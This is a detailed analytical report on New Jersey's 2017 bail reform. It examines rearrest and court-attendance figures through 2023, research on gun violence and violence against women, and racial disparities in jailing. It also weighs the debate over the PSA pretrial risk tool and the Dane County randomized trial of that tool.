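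In its full report, the Judiciary gave a better reason for caution. Its researchers had trouble matching people across the 2014 records, so they could more easily have failed to link a released defendant to a later arrest. If they missed 7 percent of the people with new indictable charges in 2014 and none in 2017, the whole increase in indictable charges would disappear. For new charges of any kind, the figure is 10 percent.

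Missing data can also hide an increase in new charges. If researchers lost track of many minor cases from 2014, the remaining defendants would be riskier than the full group, and the true 2014 rate would be lower than 24.2 percent. The data are therefore evidence against a large increase, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

Alexander Shalom of the ACLU of New Jersey told WHYY that people were "getting rearrested at the same rates" and called the result "an unmitigated victory". He had better evidence for his statement in *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?* (Penton, 2019) that the data refuted the bail industry's prediction that "no one would show up in court".

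Jeff Clayton, who directed the American Bail Coalition, an industry group, told Penton that he did not dispute the statistics. He argued that a major reason the jail population fell was that police were issuing more summonses, and that the state "did not need a constitutional amendment to achieve this". Summonses account for about half of the drop in average time to release, but they can't explain why people with warrants also got out sooner.

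His point about summonses also shows a weakness in the courts' comparison. Defendants with a summons went home without bail in both years, so ending money bail changed nothing for most of the people in the data. Only 46 percent of defendants in 2014 had a warrant. If attendance fell only among defendants with a warrant, the average for all defendants would fall less than half as much.

Looking only at people with warrants would not fix this, because the 2017 group was riskier. Comparing people who had the same PSA score in both years would avoid both problems, and the researchers already had scores for the 2014 defendants.

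### Outcomes through 2023

The most recent figures, which the courts released in January 2026, cover people arrested in 2023 (Lowrey, 2026, *NJ Courts Report Bail Reform Successes, COVID Snags*). The table combines four of the New Jersey Judiciary's annual reports. "Serious" charges are those under the No Early Release Act, which covers the most severe violent crimes, and other gun charges under the Graves Act. The last column gives the share of cases that courts closed by 31 October of the following year.

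| Year of arrest | Court dates attended | New indictable charge | New disorderly persons charge | New serious charge | Cases closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 92.7% | 12.7% | 11.5% | – | 80.4% |
| 2017 | 89.4% | 13.7% | 13.2% | 2.3% | 78.2% |
| 2018 | 89.9% | 13.8% | 12.9% | 0.7% | 77.1% |
| 2019 | 90.9% | 13.7–13.8% | – | – | 66.1% |
| 2020 | 97.1% | 20.3% | 11.4% | 1.3% | 47.7% |
| 2021 | over 90% | 20.7% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 49.5% |
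| 2022 | over 90% | 20.5% | 13.1% | 1.5% | 53.6% |
| 2023 | over 90% | 17.6% | 13.6% | 1% | 46.9% |

The rate of new indictable charges rose by almost half in 2020 and stayed near 20 percent for three years. It fell to 17.6 percent in 2023, a drop the Judiciary emphasizes, but the rate of new disorderly persons charges rose that year. Adding the two rates, as the courts did for 2014 and 2017, gives 31.2 percent for 2023, down from 33.6 percent in 2022 but well above the 26.9 percent in CJR's first year.

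According to the courts' figures, more than a quarter of the people arrested in 2018 faced a new charge, as did almost a third of those arrested in 2020. These figures contradict the reconvened Joint Committee on Criminal Justice's 2023 statement that "nearly all" released defendants finish their pretrial period without a new charge.

New serious charges are much rarer. Among the 76,100 people whom courts or police released after an arrest in 2020, the New Jersey Judiciary counted 482 with a new No Early Release Act charge and 484 with another Graves Act charge. Together they make up 1.3 percent of the people released, but these are the cases most likely to make the news, and 966 in a year is enough for regular news coverage.

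The serious category leaves out a lot of violence, including simple assault. Even among defendants without a PSA violence flag, about 8.5 percent faced a new violent charge of some kind in 2021 and 2022. A politician could cite 1.5 percent or 8.5 percent for the same defendants, depending on how they define "violent."

The one-year drop in serious charges from 2.3 to 0.7 percent is also somewhat doubtful. The overall rate of new indictable charges did not change between 2017 and 2018, and no obvious policy change would explain such a steep drop in the most serious ones. The New Jersey Judiciary called the drop significant in one part of its 2019 report and described the two years' rates as "virtually the same" in another. Researchers may have classified charges differently in the two years.

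### More time in which to face a new charge

Slower courts probably explain much of the jump in 2020, because people whose cases take longer have more time to face a new charge. The PSA's formula stayed the same throughout these years, so a change in it can't explain the jump.

Suppose a released defendant has the same chance *r* of a new indictable charge in every month. The chance of at least one such charge in *t* months is then:

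1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

With *r* at 1.84 percent, 13.8 percent of defendants face a new charge within 8 months, and 20.5 percent do within about 12.4 months. The second period is about 54 percent longer than the first. A slowdown of that size would turn the 2018 rate into the 2022 rate even if no defendant's monthly risk rose.

The actual slowdown was about this large. The average pretrial period was 346 days for people arrested in 2021, and the Joint Committee estimated that cases took over 100 days longer than before the pandemic. If the earlier average was about 240 days, the period grew by 44 percent, which would raise a rate of 13.8 percent to about 19 percent. This estimate is rough because monthly risk is not constant and researchers stop following people whose cases outlast the study period.

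Two other facts don't fit this explanation. If the slowdown was 54 percent, longer cases should also have raised the rate of new disorderly persons charges from 12.9 percent to about 19 percent, but the rate fell to 11.4 percent in 2020. Between 2021 and 2023, the average pretrial period shortened only from 346 to 337 days. By the same formula, that would lower the rate of new indictable charges from 20.7 to about 20.2 percent, but it fell to 17.6 percent. Crime, policing or the mix of people in the data must have changed as well.

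Slower courts also helped raise the number of people on release at any one time, from 30,000 in January 2020 to 46,000 in 2023, according to the Joint Committee on Criminal Justice. Even if each person's monthly risk of arrest had stayed the same, police would have arrested about 50% more people on release each month. A rise in these arrests is therefore not enough by itself to show that defendants had become more dangerous.

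Dividing the number of new charges by the total months defendants spent on release would largely remove the effect of slower courts. Safety analysts make a similar adjustment when they count car crashes per mile driven.

### Who disappeared from the records

The New Jersey Judiciary also found that the number of people with new indictable charges hardly changed in 2020. The rate rose because the number of released defendants in the data fell sharply. Police filed fewer complaints during the pandemic, and courts expunged many of the minor ones.

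About 15,450 of the 76,100 released defendants, or 20.3 percent, faced a new indictable charge. If the roughly 18,000 people with expunged records had all been on release and none had faced such a charge, including them would lower the rate to 16.4 percent. Expungement could account for up to 3.9 points of the 6.5-point increase since 2018. Its actual effect is probably smaller, since some of the people with expunged records must have faced new indictable charges.

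Changes in marijuana law probably pushed the rates down. In February 2021, the Attorney General called for the immediate dismissal of specified marijuana charges. A released defendant caught with marijuana could count as a failure in 2018 but might not in 2022. This may be one reason disorderly persons charges did not rise along with indictable ones.

Slower cases, missing records and the national rise in crime in 2020 could together explain more than the whole increase. The published rates can't show how much each contributed, so they are weak evidence that CJR began to fail in 2020 or that it was working better by 2023.

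### Remote hearings and the record attendance of 2020

Court appearance seemed to improve while new charges rose. Defendants in the 2019 group missed 9.1 percent of their court dates, compared with 2.9 percent in the 2020 group. The courts had moved most hearings to phone and video in March 2020, so defendants no longer had to find a ride or take a day off work. Some of the improvement is probably real, but it came from how courts held hearings rather than from how judges decided whom to release.

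The New Jersey Judiciary warns that true court attendance during the pandemic may have been slightly lower than reported because of how courts recorded absences. It says municipal courts gave people who missed a hearing a new date without issuing a bench warrant, which is an order to arrest someone for not appearing.

Unrecorded absences could, in principle, raise the measured attendance rate substantially. Suppose defendants miss 100 of 1,000 court dates, and 50 of those absences are in municipal court. If municipal courts stop recording absences, the measured attendance rate rises from 90 to 95 percent, even though defendants still miss 100 dates.

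The mix of hearings probably changed too. New Jersey averaged more than 2,200 indictments a month in 2019 but 313 a month from April to December 2020, so far fewer defendants would have had the hearings that follow an indictment. Attendance at those hearings may differ from attendance at short municipal hearings.

Supporters of CJR have nonetheless treated the 2020 figure as a result of the reform. The Joint Committee on Criminal Justice compared it with 92.7 percent in 2014 to argue that defendants now "appear for court more consistently than before". Arnold Ventures, which funds the PSA, reported attendance of 91 percent in 2019 and 97 percent in 2020 under a heading about more people than ever coming to court. But in every year of CJR before the pandemic, including 2019, defendants missed a larger share of their court dates than they had under money bail.

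Attendance has stayed above 90 percent since 2020, while many hearings have returned to courtrooms. The New Jersey Judiciary attributes part of this high attendance to virtual hearings. If that is right, virtual hearings may have improved attendance more than any part of the 2017 reform, and courts that still rely on money bail could adopt them too.

### Gun violence across the state

Rates of new charges cover only people on release and depend on whom police arrest. They also can't show whether the public became less safe, because people who would have been in jail under the old system may now commit crimes. The New Jersey Judiciary pointed to State Police figures showing that crime fell after CJR began, but crime might have fallen without it.

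*Evaluating Firearm Violence After New Jersey's Cash Bail Reform* (Jahn, Simes and Jay, 2024) used the synthetic control method to estimate the reform's effect on gun violence. This method combines data from other states to represent New Jersey without the reform. In a simple example with invented numbers, New Jersey has 1.3 gun deaths per 100,000 people in a typical quarter before 2017, while state A has 1.2 and state B has 1.6. A mix of 75 percent A and 25 percent B matches New Jersey exactly. If the mix's rate later falls to 1.2 and New Jersey's falls to 1.1, the estimated effect of the reform is 0.1 fewer deaths per 100,000.

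The study compared New Jersey with 36 states that had not changed their pretrial detention rules, using quarterly data from 2014 through 2019. The researchers matched the states on past gun violence and on factors such as crime, jail populations, education and urbanization. New Jersey had less gun violence than most of the other states, and an ordinary average can't be lower than every value in it, so they used a version of the method that allows negative weights. New York received the largest positive weight.

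The researchers counted gun deaths, excluding suicides, from death records. They took fatal and nonfatal shootings from the Gun Violence Archive, a nonprofit database. Neither count depends on whether police charge anyone. Gun deaths in New Jersey fell from 1,382 in the three years before CJR to 1,219 in the three years after, while shootings rose slightly from 2,562 to 2,620.

New Jersey had an estimated 0.26 fewer deaths and 0.24 fewer shootings per 100,000 people than the synthetic New Jersey, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results were similar for Black, white and Hispanic residents, and when the researchers added suicides or adjusted for gun laws and gun ownership. They also ran placebo tests using 2015 or 2016 as the reform's start date, and correctly found no effect on gun deaths.

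Jahn and colleagues conclude that the reform did not influence gun violence, which is a stronger claim than their estimates support. In one quarter, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.72 fewer to 2.70 more shootings per 100,000. The state averaged about 2.5 per quarter, so that interval includes both a decrease and a very large increase.

A realistic effect might also be too small for the study to detect. Suppose CJR kept 4,000 more people out of jail at any given time, and 1 in 100 of them shot someone each year. That would add 40 shootings a year to a total of about 870, an increase of less than 5 percent. The study is good evidence against a surge in gun violence, but it can't rule out an increase of that size.

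A law removing guns from people convicted of domestic violence took effect at the same time as CJR. If it prevented some shootings, it could have masked an increase caused by the bail changes. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for male victims only, because intimate partners commit about 6 percent of killings of men but 34 percent of killings of women. They again found no significant change. They stopped at 2019 to avoid the pandemic's disruption, so their results don't cover the years when the rate of new indictable charges was near 20 percent.

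### Fatal violence against women

Opponents of bail reform had warned in particular about violence against women, because an abusive partner may go home soon after an arrest. *Examining Changes in Fatal Violence Against Women After Bail Reform in New Jersey* (Riley, Adhia and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with 21 comparison states and data from 2015 through 2019.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of CJR | p-value |
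|---|---|---|
| Killings by an intimate partner | −0.11 per 100,000 women | 0.1 |
| Killings during or around pregnancy | +0.28 per 100,000 births | 0.8 |
| All killings of adult women | −0.03 per 100,000 women | 0.1 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the reform had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these results meets that threshold.

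The raw figures look more favorable to CJR. *Analyzing the Impact of Bail Reform on Fatal Violence Against Women* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that killings by intimate partners fell from 0.68 to 0.54 per 100,000 women in New Jersey and rose from 0.88 to 1.03 in the comparison states. Subtracting the comparison states' change from New Jersey's suggests a drop of 0.29 per 100,000. Riley and colleagues estimated a much smaller drop because they gave more weight to the states that had most resembled New Jersey.

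These rates are based on few deaths. New Jersey has about 3.6 million adult women, so 0.68 and 0.54 per 100,000 are roughly 24 and 19 killings a year, and a handful of cases could change the result. The researchers also had only two years of pre-reform data for matching New Jersey to other states.

The domestic violence gun law is also a bigger problem here than in the study of shootings. It was meant to protect the women whose deaths this study counts, so the analysis can't be limited to men. The law may have prevented some deaths while CJR caused others, or neither may have had any effect.

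These figures do not measure nonfatal abuse, which is far more common than homicide. If a woman's partner returns from jail after two days and threatens her, the threat would not appear in the study. It might appear in the courts' data on new charges, but only if she calls the police and they charge him.

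## Racial disparities after the reform

On 3 October 2018, New Jersey's jails held about 3,000 fewer Black people than on the same day in 2012, but Black people still made up 54 percent of the jail population. WHYY reported that the reform had apparently done little about racial disparity among people in jail, while Grant wrote that CJR had reduced the disparity between Black and white defendants in time spent in jail. Both statements fit the data because they rely on different measures.

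### Four measures of the same change

An absolute disparity is the difference between two groups, such as how many more days Black defendants wait for release. A relative disparity is the ratio between them, such as how many times as long Black defendants wait. The table shows both alongside the jail counts.

| Measure | Before CJR | Under CJR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people in jail, 2012 and 2018 | – | about 3,000 fewer | Large fall |
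| Black share of the jail population, 2012 and 2018 | 54% | 54% | None |
| Black–white gap in average time to release, 2014 and 2017 | 5.4 days | 2.1 days | Down 61% |
| Black–white ratio of average time to release, 2014 and 2017 | 2.0 | 1.7 | Down 15% |

The number of Black people in jail fell the most because they were the largest group there. If a jail holding 540 Black people and 460 others releases 40 percent of each group, it will hold 216 fewer Black people and 184 fewer others, and the Black share will still be 54 percent. New Jersey came close to this. Its jails held about 3,000 fewer Black people, 1,500 fewer white people and 1,300 fewer Hispanic people, while the white share rose from 28 to 30 percent and the Hispanic share fell from 18 to 16 percent. The figure of 3,000 depends on Grant's unexplained total for 2012. With VanNostrand's total of 13,003, the drop would be about 2,400.

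The figures on time to release cover defendants who got out before their cases ended. Between 2014 and 2017, the average wait fell from 10.7 days to 5.0 for Black defendants and from 5.3 to 2.9 for white defendants. (Grant's chart calls the gap between them "percentage points", but the unit is days.)

The gap in days narrowed largely because waits fell for both groups. If both groups' waits fall by the same percentage, the gap shrinks by that percentage too, and the ratio stays the same. White defendants' waits fell by 45 percent. An equal percentage fall for Black defendants would have cut their average to about 5.9 days and the gap to about 3 days. Black defendants' waits fell further than that, but the extra drop accounts for only about a quarter of the narrowing.

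Even the modest fall in the ratio may be partly because the researchers counted a same-day release as one day. If every wait includes that extra day, subtracting it gives averages of 9.7 and 4.3 days in 2014, and 4.0 and 1.9 days in 2017. The ratio then falls only from 2.3 to 2.1. Subtracting the day doesn't change either year's gap in days.

The averages also leave out anyone who stayed in jail until the case ended. In 2014, a defendant who raised the bail money after two months added 60 days to the calculation, but in 2017 a defendant whom a judge detained until trial added nothing. If judges detained a larger share of Black defendants, the average for Black defendants would be misleadingly low.

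Grant's figures for total time in jail include detained people, so they avoid this problem. Total time fell by 10.3 days for Black defendants and 5.2 days for white defendants. These are probably averages over everyone charged, not just people with warrants, whose overall average fell by 25 days. The gap between the groups narrowed by about five days. But if Black defendants had been spending twice as long in jail before the reform, a drop twice as large would leave the ratio unchanged.

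The two measures diverge more sharply in New York. Skemer, Picard and colleagues report in *Promising Strategies for Reforming Pretrial Justice Systems* that New York's jail population fell by 30 percent between January 2019 and January 2020, as judges anticipated a new bail law. Black people in New York City were 5.4 times as likely as white people to be in jail before the drop and 6.3 times as likely after it. Suppose the white jailing rate fell from 10 to 6 per 10,000 people and the Black rate from 54 to 37.8. The drop per 10,000 would be about four times as large for Black people, but the ratio would still rise to 6.3.

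The gap in days reflects the benefit of a shorter stay to the person jailed, who may keep a job by going home after five days instead of eleven, whatever happens to anyone else. The ratio is more useful for judging whether the burden falls evenly. ACLU-NJ considered both measures when the 2018 data came out. Its attorney Alexander Shalom welcomed the fall in jailing but said that a system with fewer people in jail and the same disparities was "simply not good enough".

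### The Black share since 2018

The Black share of the jail population was still about 54 percent in October 2019, according to the New Jersey Judiciary. It rose to nearly 60 percent in 2020 and stayed there in 2021, then fell in each of the next three years. These percentages come from the courts' one-day counts and cover only Black, white and Hispanic people.

| October count | Black | White | Hispanic |
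|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| 2018 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 2022 | 58.8% | 22% | 19.2% |
| 2023 | 57.4% | 22% | 20.5% |
| 2024 | 55.9% | 23% | 21.3% |

In the 2020 census, 15.2 percent of the state's residents identified as Black. If that share was the same in every year, Black residents were about 6.5 times as likely as everyone else to be in jail in 2018, 8.4 times in 2021 and 7.1 times in 2024. These ratios are slightly too high, because the jail percentages leave out people of other races.

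The Judiciary emphasizes the three years of decline. By 2024 the Black share had nearly returned to its 2018 level, but the white share had not. The Black share alone doesn't show how much the disparity grew. The jails held 1.9 Black people for every white person in 2012, 1.8 in 2018, and about 2.5 in 2024.

Some of the change may come from how officials recorded ethnicity. The courts' complaint system now has a separate indicator for Hispanic ethnicity, and the Judiciary warns that this may have shifted its racial breakdown of complaints. If jail records changed similarly, people once listed as white could now appear as Hispanic. Between the 2018 and 2022 counts, the number of white people in jail fell by about 500 and the number of Hispanic people rose by about 400, which would fit that explanation. It can't explain why the number of Black people rose by about 900, from roughly 4,600 to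 5,500.

Longer jail stays since the pandemic more likely caused that increase. The people judges detain tend to face serious charges. In the 2022 count, 73 percent of Black people in jail faced or were serving time for first- or second-degree crimes, the two most serious levels, compared with 53.5 percent of white people. Longer stays for people with serious charges would have raised the Black share of the jail population even if judges had decided every case as they did in 2019.

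The same difference in charges is weak evidence about how judges treat the two groups. A smaller share of the Black people in jail have minor charges, whereas one would expect a larger share if judges were jailing Black defendants on weaker grounds. But police and prosecutors choose the charges, so a racial difference in their choices would make the judges' decisions look fairer than they were.

The Black share of women in jail fell from 44 percent in 2012 to 34 percent in 2018, one of the few clear changes in the jail population's racial makeup that Grant could report. But it was back to 45 percent in 2022 and stood at 47.4 percent in 2024. There are few women in New Jersey's jails, and the Judiciary cautions that their percentages fluctuate. That caution applies to the low 2018 figure as well as the later ones.

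### Where the gap opens

The courts publish the Black share of complaints, warrants and people in jail. Comparing each stage with the one before it shows roughly where the disparity arises. The last column is calculated from the Judiciary's 2023 figures, except that the share for complaints is a range covering 2020 to 2023.

| Stage | Black share | Black people compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
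| State residents | 15.2% | – |
| Complaints | 43.9–45.3% | Charged about 4.5 times as often |
| Complaint-warrants | 52.1% | 1.3 to 1.4 times as likely to get a warrant once charged |
| People in jail on 4 October | 57.4% | 1.2 times as many in jail for each warrant |

Multiplying the three ratios gives about 7.5, the overall disparity in jailing that year. By far the largest part arose before a judge saw the case. If every decision after the complaint had affected Black and other defendants equally, Black people would still have made up about 45 percent of the people in jail, three times their share of the population.

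The calculation is rough because it counts complaints, so someone charged three times counts three times, and because expungement has removed many minor cases. The ratio of 1.2 in the last row reflects longer stays as well as more frequent detention. The ratios do not measure discrimination, because they do not compare people with the same charges and records. They do show a limit on what a change in bail rules could have achieved, since CJR mostly governs what happens after an arrest.

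### MDRC's study of Black and white defendants

The *New Jersey Criminal Justice Reform Advancing Racial Equity (NJ CARE) Study* sets out MDRC's plan for a second study, which would estimate CJR's effect on Black and white defendants separately. Researchers would apply the method from MDRC's 2019 evaluation, an interrupted time series, to records of nearly 900,000 arrests from 2014 through 2017, then test whether the gap between the two groups had changed. Black and white people account for more than 90 percent of the arrests.

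*Can Bail Reform Improve Racial Equity and Perceptions of Fairness* (Anderson, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) found that CJR benefited both groups. More people received a summons and went home immediately, and those who went to jail got out sooner. But racial disparities persisted throughout the pretrial system, and the researchers found no meaningful reduction where the disparity had been larger before CJR. The gaps were widest in arrest rates and initial jail bookings, which fits the pattern in the courts' later figures.

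This is better evidence than the drop from 5.4 days to 2.1, because it accounts for earlier trends. The two findings are compatible, since faster release can narrow the gap between Black and white defendants in days spent in jail while leaving Black residents far more likely to enter jail. But the study's data end in 2017, so it doesn't explain the rise in the Black share in 2020 or the decline that followed.

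Anderson and Wasserman's team also interviewed former defendants in New Jersey, who said that ending money bail had made the system fairer. They wanted courts to listen to each person, consider individual circumstances, explain decisions openly, impose the least restrictive conditions and employ a more diverse staff. A risk score like the PSA can help with openness because its weights are public, but the PSA's formula leaves out jobs, family and housing, so it does little for people who want a judge to consider their circumstances.

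The researchers point out that racial equity was not an explicit goal of CJR, but Grant calls equal treatment regardless of race, ethnicity or gender a "fundamental mission" of the reform. A court can apply the same rules to every defendant and still leave the disparity in place if defendants' charges and records already differ by race.

### How a formula without race carries disparity forward

None of the PSA's nine factors is race, and Grant describes them as "race- and gender-neutral". But most of them record what police and courts did to a person in the past. If police were more likely to charge Black residents than white residents for the same conduct, Black residents would have more points when police next arrested them.

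Suppose two 25-year-old men, Adams and Baker, have behaved the same way. Each committed a minor offense at 20 and carried illegal drugs last month. Police caught Adams both times, so he has a disorderly persons conviction and a pending charge. They never caught Baker. Police now arrest both men for the same theft.

| | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear: pending charge | 1 point | 0 |
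| Failure to appear: prior conviction | 1 point | 0 |
| Failure-to-appear score | 3 | 1 |
| New criminal activity: pending charge | 3 points | 0 |
| New criminal activity: disorderly persons conviction | 1 point | 0 |
| New-criminal-activity score | 3 | 1 |

Since May 2017, a 3 on either scale has been enough for an officer to seek a warrant under the Attorney General's guidelines. Adams may therefore go to jail while Baker goes home with a summons, even if the officer applies the guidelines to both men in the same way.

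The same thing can happen to whole groups. If 40 of every 100 people arrested in one neighborhood have a pending charge, and 20 of every 100 in another, people arrested in the first neighborhood will be twice as likely to become candidates for a warrant on that ground alone. Inequality in earlier arrests therefore carries over to the latest one, even when everyone is scored by the same rules.

Pretrial detention can also raise a defendant's later scores. Defendants in jail plead guilty more often, and a guilty plea counts as a conviction on the next PSA. A sentence to jail or prison adds 2 more points to the score for new criminal activity. If police arrest Adams again before his two open cases end, the DMF will recommend against release whatever his scores are, because he will have two earlier arrests with charges pending.

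Slow courts make this worse, because charges stay pending longer. Suppose police bring 20 charges a year per 100 residents in one neighborhood and 10 in another. If cases last eight months, the first neighborhood has about 13 pending charges per 100 residents and the second has about 7. If cases last a year, they have 20 and 10. The ratio is still two to one, but the gap has grown by half without any change in policing or in the formula.

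Records can differ because of behavior as well as policing. If Baker had never committed the earlier offenses, the gap in scores would reflect a difference in behavior. The formula treats both cases alike because it uses only the record.

Past disparities can also affect decisions made without the PSA. A judge without a score would still see Adams's conviction and pending charge, and might give them more weight than the formula does. The PSA limits some of the effect of repeated minor arrests, because it counts disorderly persons convictions only once. Whether it makes disparities worse depends on what judges would do with the same file without the score.

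Charge-based rules can also contribute to disparities, independently of the scores. The DMF recommends against release for many serious charges, and among people in New Jersey's jails, Black and Hispanic people are more likely than white people to face first- or second-degree charges. If the same is true of everyone with a warrant, each charge added to the automatic list affects those groups more. The Fund for New Jersey, a foundation that works on state policy, opposes new presumptions of detention for this kind of case. It wants prosecutors to prove danger from the specific facts or the defendant's history instead of the type of charge. That would have helped Hassan Travis, who had no record, but considering history would not help Adams.

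### The case against risk tools

By 2018 many places were considering replacing money bail with a risk tool. That summer, more than 100 civil rights, digital justice and community organizations issued a joint statement of concern, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. The signers considered money bail a source of unequal detention, but feared that risk tools would replace it with another.

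The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had long encouraged courts to adopt risk tools, reversed its position in February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* argues that the tools are built from data reflecting structural racism, "regardless of their science, brand, or age", and that using such data deepens the inequity. The Institute admitted that it had heard the same objections about three years earlier and had not taken them seriously enough.

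The Institute's argument has two parts that need different evidence. The first, about data, concerns how the tools work, as in the example of Adams and Baker, and applies to any formula that uses criminal records. The second concerns results. The Institute had expected risk tools to lower jail populations and reduce racial disparities, but it wrote that some places released many more people and many did not, and that disparities persisted in both groups.

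New Jersey's record supports the Institute's disappointment with the tools better than its claim that they make inequality worse. The Black share of the jail population was the same in 2018 as in 2012. Anderson and Wasserman's team found that disparities remained but did not find that CJR had created them. The rise in 2020 came three years after the state adopted the PSA, when the pandemic had disrupted the courts.

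The Institute had always opposed using the tools to decide whom to detain. Under its new position, it also opposed using them to set conditions of release, such as reporting visits, curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring. Instead of the tools, it recommended more citations, adversarial detention hearings for a limited number of serious charges, and help with needs such as transportation and behavioral health treatment. New Jersey adopted several of these alternatives together with the tool that the Institute now rejects. The state relies heavily on summonses, which work like citations, and gives defendants a lawyer and a hearing before detention.

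### What the defenders answer

The PSA's developer, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), replied to the coalition within days. It objected to the idea that courts hand the decision to a tool, saying judges can choose whether to consider the score. It agreed that risk tools should be transparent, reduce racial disparity and involve the community, and that independent researchers should validate them regularly. It also said early research showed the approach could help address racial disparities.

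New Jersey law does leave judges free to ignore the score, but a biased score can still influence them, so the objection about data remains. If judges do ignore the score, it can't reduce disparities.

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022) give a fuller defense in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, arguing that the tools can help reduce detention for both people of color and white people, provided that courts use the results. Detention could fall for both groups without changing the ratio between them, so this argument does not contradict the Institute's complaint that disparities persisted.

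*Pretrial Assessments* (2024), from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, distinguishes disparity from bias, which people in the dispute often confuse. A tool shows disparity if its results differ between groups, and bias if it labels a group as higher or lower risk than the group's actual outcomes justify. A well-calibrated tool can therefore show disparity without bias.

NAPSA reviews 17 studies of pretrial tools, 16 of which tested for racial differences. It lists 12 as finding no racial bias or disparity. Two studies of Minnesota's tool and one of the PSA in San Francisco found some, and a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found a problem only with predictions of missed court dates. In San Francisco, the PSA's failure-to-appear scale and violence flag did not predict equally well across races, but its scale for new criminal activity did. None of the 17 studies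 is from New Jersey.

NAPSA's summary is somewhat more favorable than the studies behind it. It marks Washington, D.C., as having no racial bias or disparity, although scores there vary by race, which NAPSA itself defines as a disparity. It gives Kentucky's 2020 study the same mark, even though that study found race affected how well the PSA predicted missed court dates. Most of these studies also test for bias by comparing scores with later arrests or charges, so they can't resolve critics' concern that the arrests themselves are unequal.

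The defenders' best argument may be that without a formula, people would still decide whom to release, and their discretion produces disparities too. In 2018, Philadelphia's district attorney created a presumption against cash bail for 25 types of nonviolent offense but left the final decision to bail magistrates. Skemer and colleagues report that the magistrates disproportionately released white defendants on recognizance, so Black defendants gained less from the change.

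Even so, NAPSA's support for risk tools does not extend to the way New Jersey uses the PSA. NAPSA says courts should never use the tools to keep people in jail, and should not use them to add burdensome conditions such as electronic monitoring. In New Jersey, a score of 6 on either scale leads to a recommendation against release, which prosecutors and judges can cite in favor of detention. Neither the Pretrial Justice Institute nor NAPSA thinks a score should lead to such a recommendation.

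## How much of the change came from the tool

The PSA probably caused only a small part of the change in New Jersey's jails after 2017, and perhaps none of it. The state's figures can't separate its effect from those of four other changes that began the same day. Better evidence comes from Wisconsin and Utah, where judges received the score in randomly selected cases. In both places the score changed some decisions, but defendants faced new charges at about the same rate with or without it. Weaker evidence from Kentucky and North Carolina supports the same conclusion.

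### Why New Jersey's figures can't isolate the score

MDRC's estimates for New Jersey compare 2017 with the trend before it, so they measure the combined effect of everything that changed that January. Jail stays of 10 days or more could have become rarer because judges stopped requiring money bail, because prosecutors now had to file a motion to keep someone in jail, or because judges read a risk score. Police also made fewer arrests, which changed the mix of people who came before a judge.

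The timing of the fall in the jail population doesn't favor the score either.

| Date | People in jail awaiting trial | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 9,235 | – |
| 1 January 2017 | 7,326 | −1,909 |
| End of 2017 | about 5,860 | about −1,470 |
| End of 2018 | 5,201 | about −660 |
| End of 2019 | 5,163 | −38 |

The figure for the end of 2017 is approximate. It is the revised January count reduced by 20 percent, the fall that the New Jersey Judiciary first reported for that year. Forty-seven percent of the fall between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018 came before the new law took effect.

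The Judiciary's first report also shows that the pretrial jail population fell 35 percent from January 2015 to January 2018, which implies a fall of about 19 percent in the two years before CJR. The revised counts show about the same fall in 2016 alone, so the decline seems to have begun that year, when courts were preparing for the new law but most judges did not yet have the risk score.

The law also limits how many defendants a judge could jail or release based on the score. Of the 142,663 defendants charged in 2017, 98,344 got a summons and 44,319 got a warrant. Prosecutors asked judges to detain 19,366 of those with warrants, and judges detained 8,043. Judges had to release the other defendants with warrants, roughly 25,000 people, whatever their scores. The score could therefore affect a judge's choice between jail and release for at most 14 percent of the people charged. It could still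 affect the conditions of release for the rest of the warrant group, and police and prosecutors use the scores before a judge does.

New Jersey could have measured the score's effect separately from that of the other changes by introducing the score a year earlier in some counties, or by giving it to judges in a random half of cases, as Dane County, Wisconsin, did.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds the first hearing after an arrest and chooses between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of these hearings, and neither in the other half. Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial and followed defendants for two years.

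This design removes most of the difficulty in attributing results to the score. Both halves had the same commissioners, laws, police and jail, so a difference in results between them should come from the score or from chance.

It also gets around part of the selective-labels problem, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains. A commissioner can mistakenly give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or faces a new charge, or require cash from someone who would have done fine without it. Only the first mistake can appear in the records.

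Suppose 200 people are randomly split into two groups of 100, and the commissioner sees risk scores for only one group. The commissioner gives signature bonds to 75 people in each group. Of those, 62 stay out of trouble in the group without scores and 65 in the group with them. Nobody knows how many of the 25 people given cash bail in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But because the split was random, the total number who would stay out of trouble if everyone got a signature bond should be about the same in both groups.

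If that total is 80, the commissioner needlessly required cash from 18 people without the score and from 15 with it. If the total is 70, the numbers are 8 and 5. The score prevents three needless cash bails either way. In general:

change in needless cash bail = people who did well on a signature bond without the score − people who did well on one with it

In this example, wrong releases fall from 13 to 10, so the score prevents six mistakes per 100 people, even though the total number of mistakes is unknown.

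The method also requires that the score affect defendants only through the commissioner's decision, and that the score in one case not affect the decision in another. The first condition is plausible, though defense lawyers also had the score and could have shared it with their clients. The second is more doubtful.

### What the score changed in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and other researchers analyzed preliminary data and found that the score had little overall effect on decisions. They found hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but no substantial change in racial differences.

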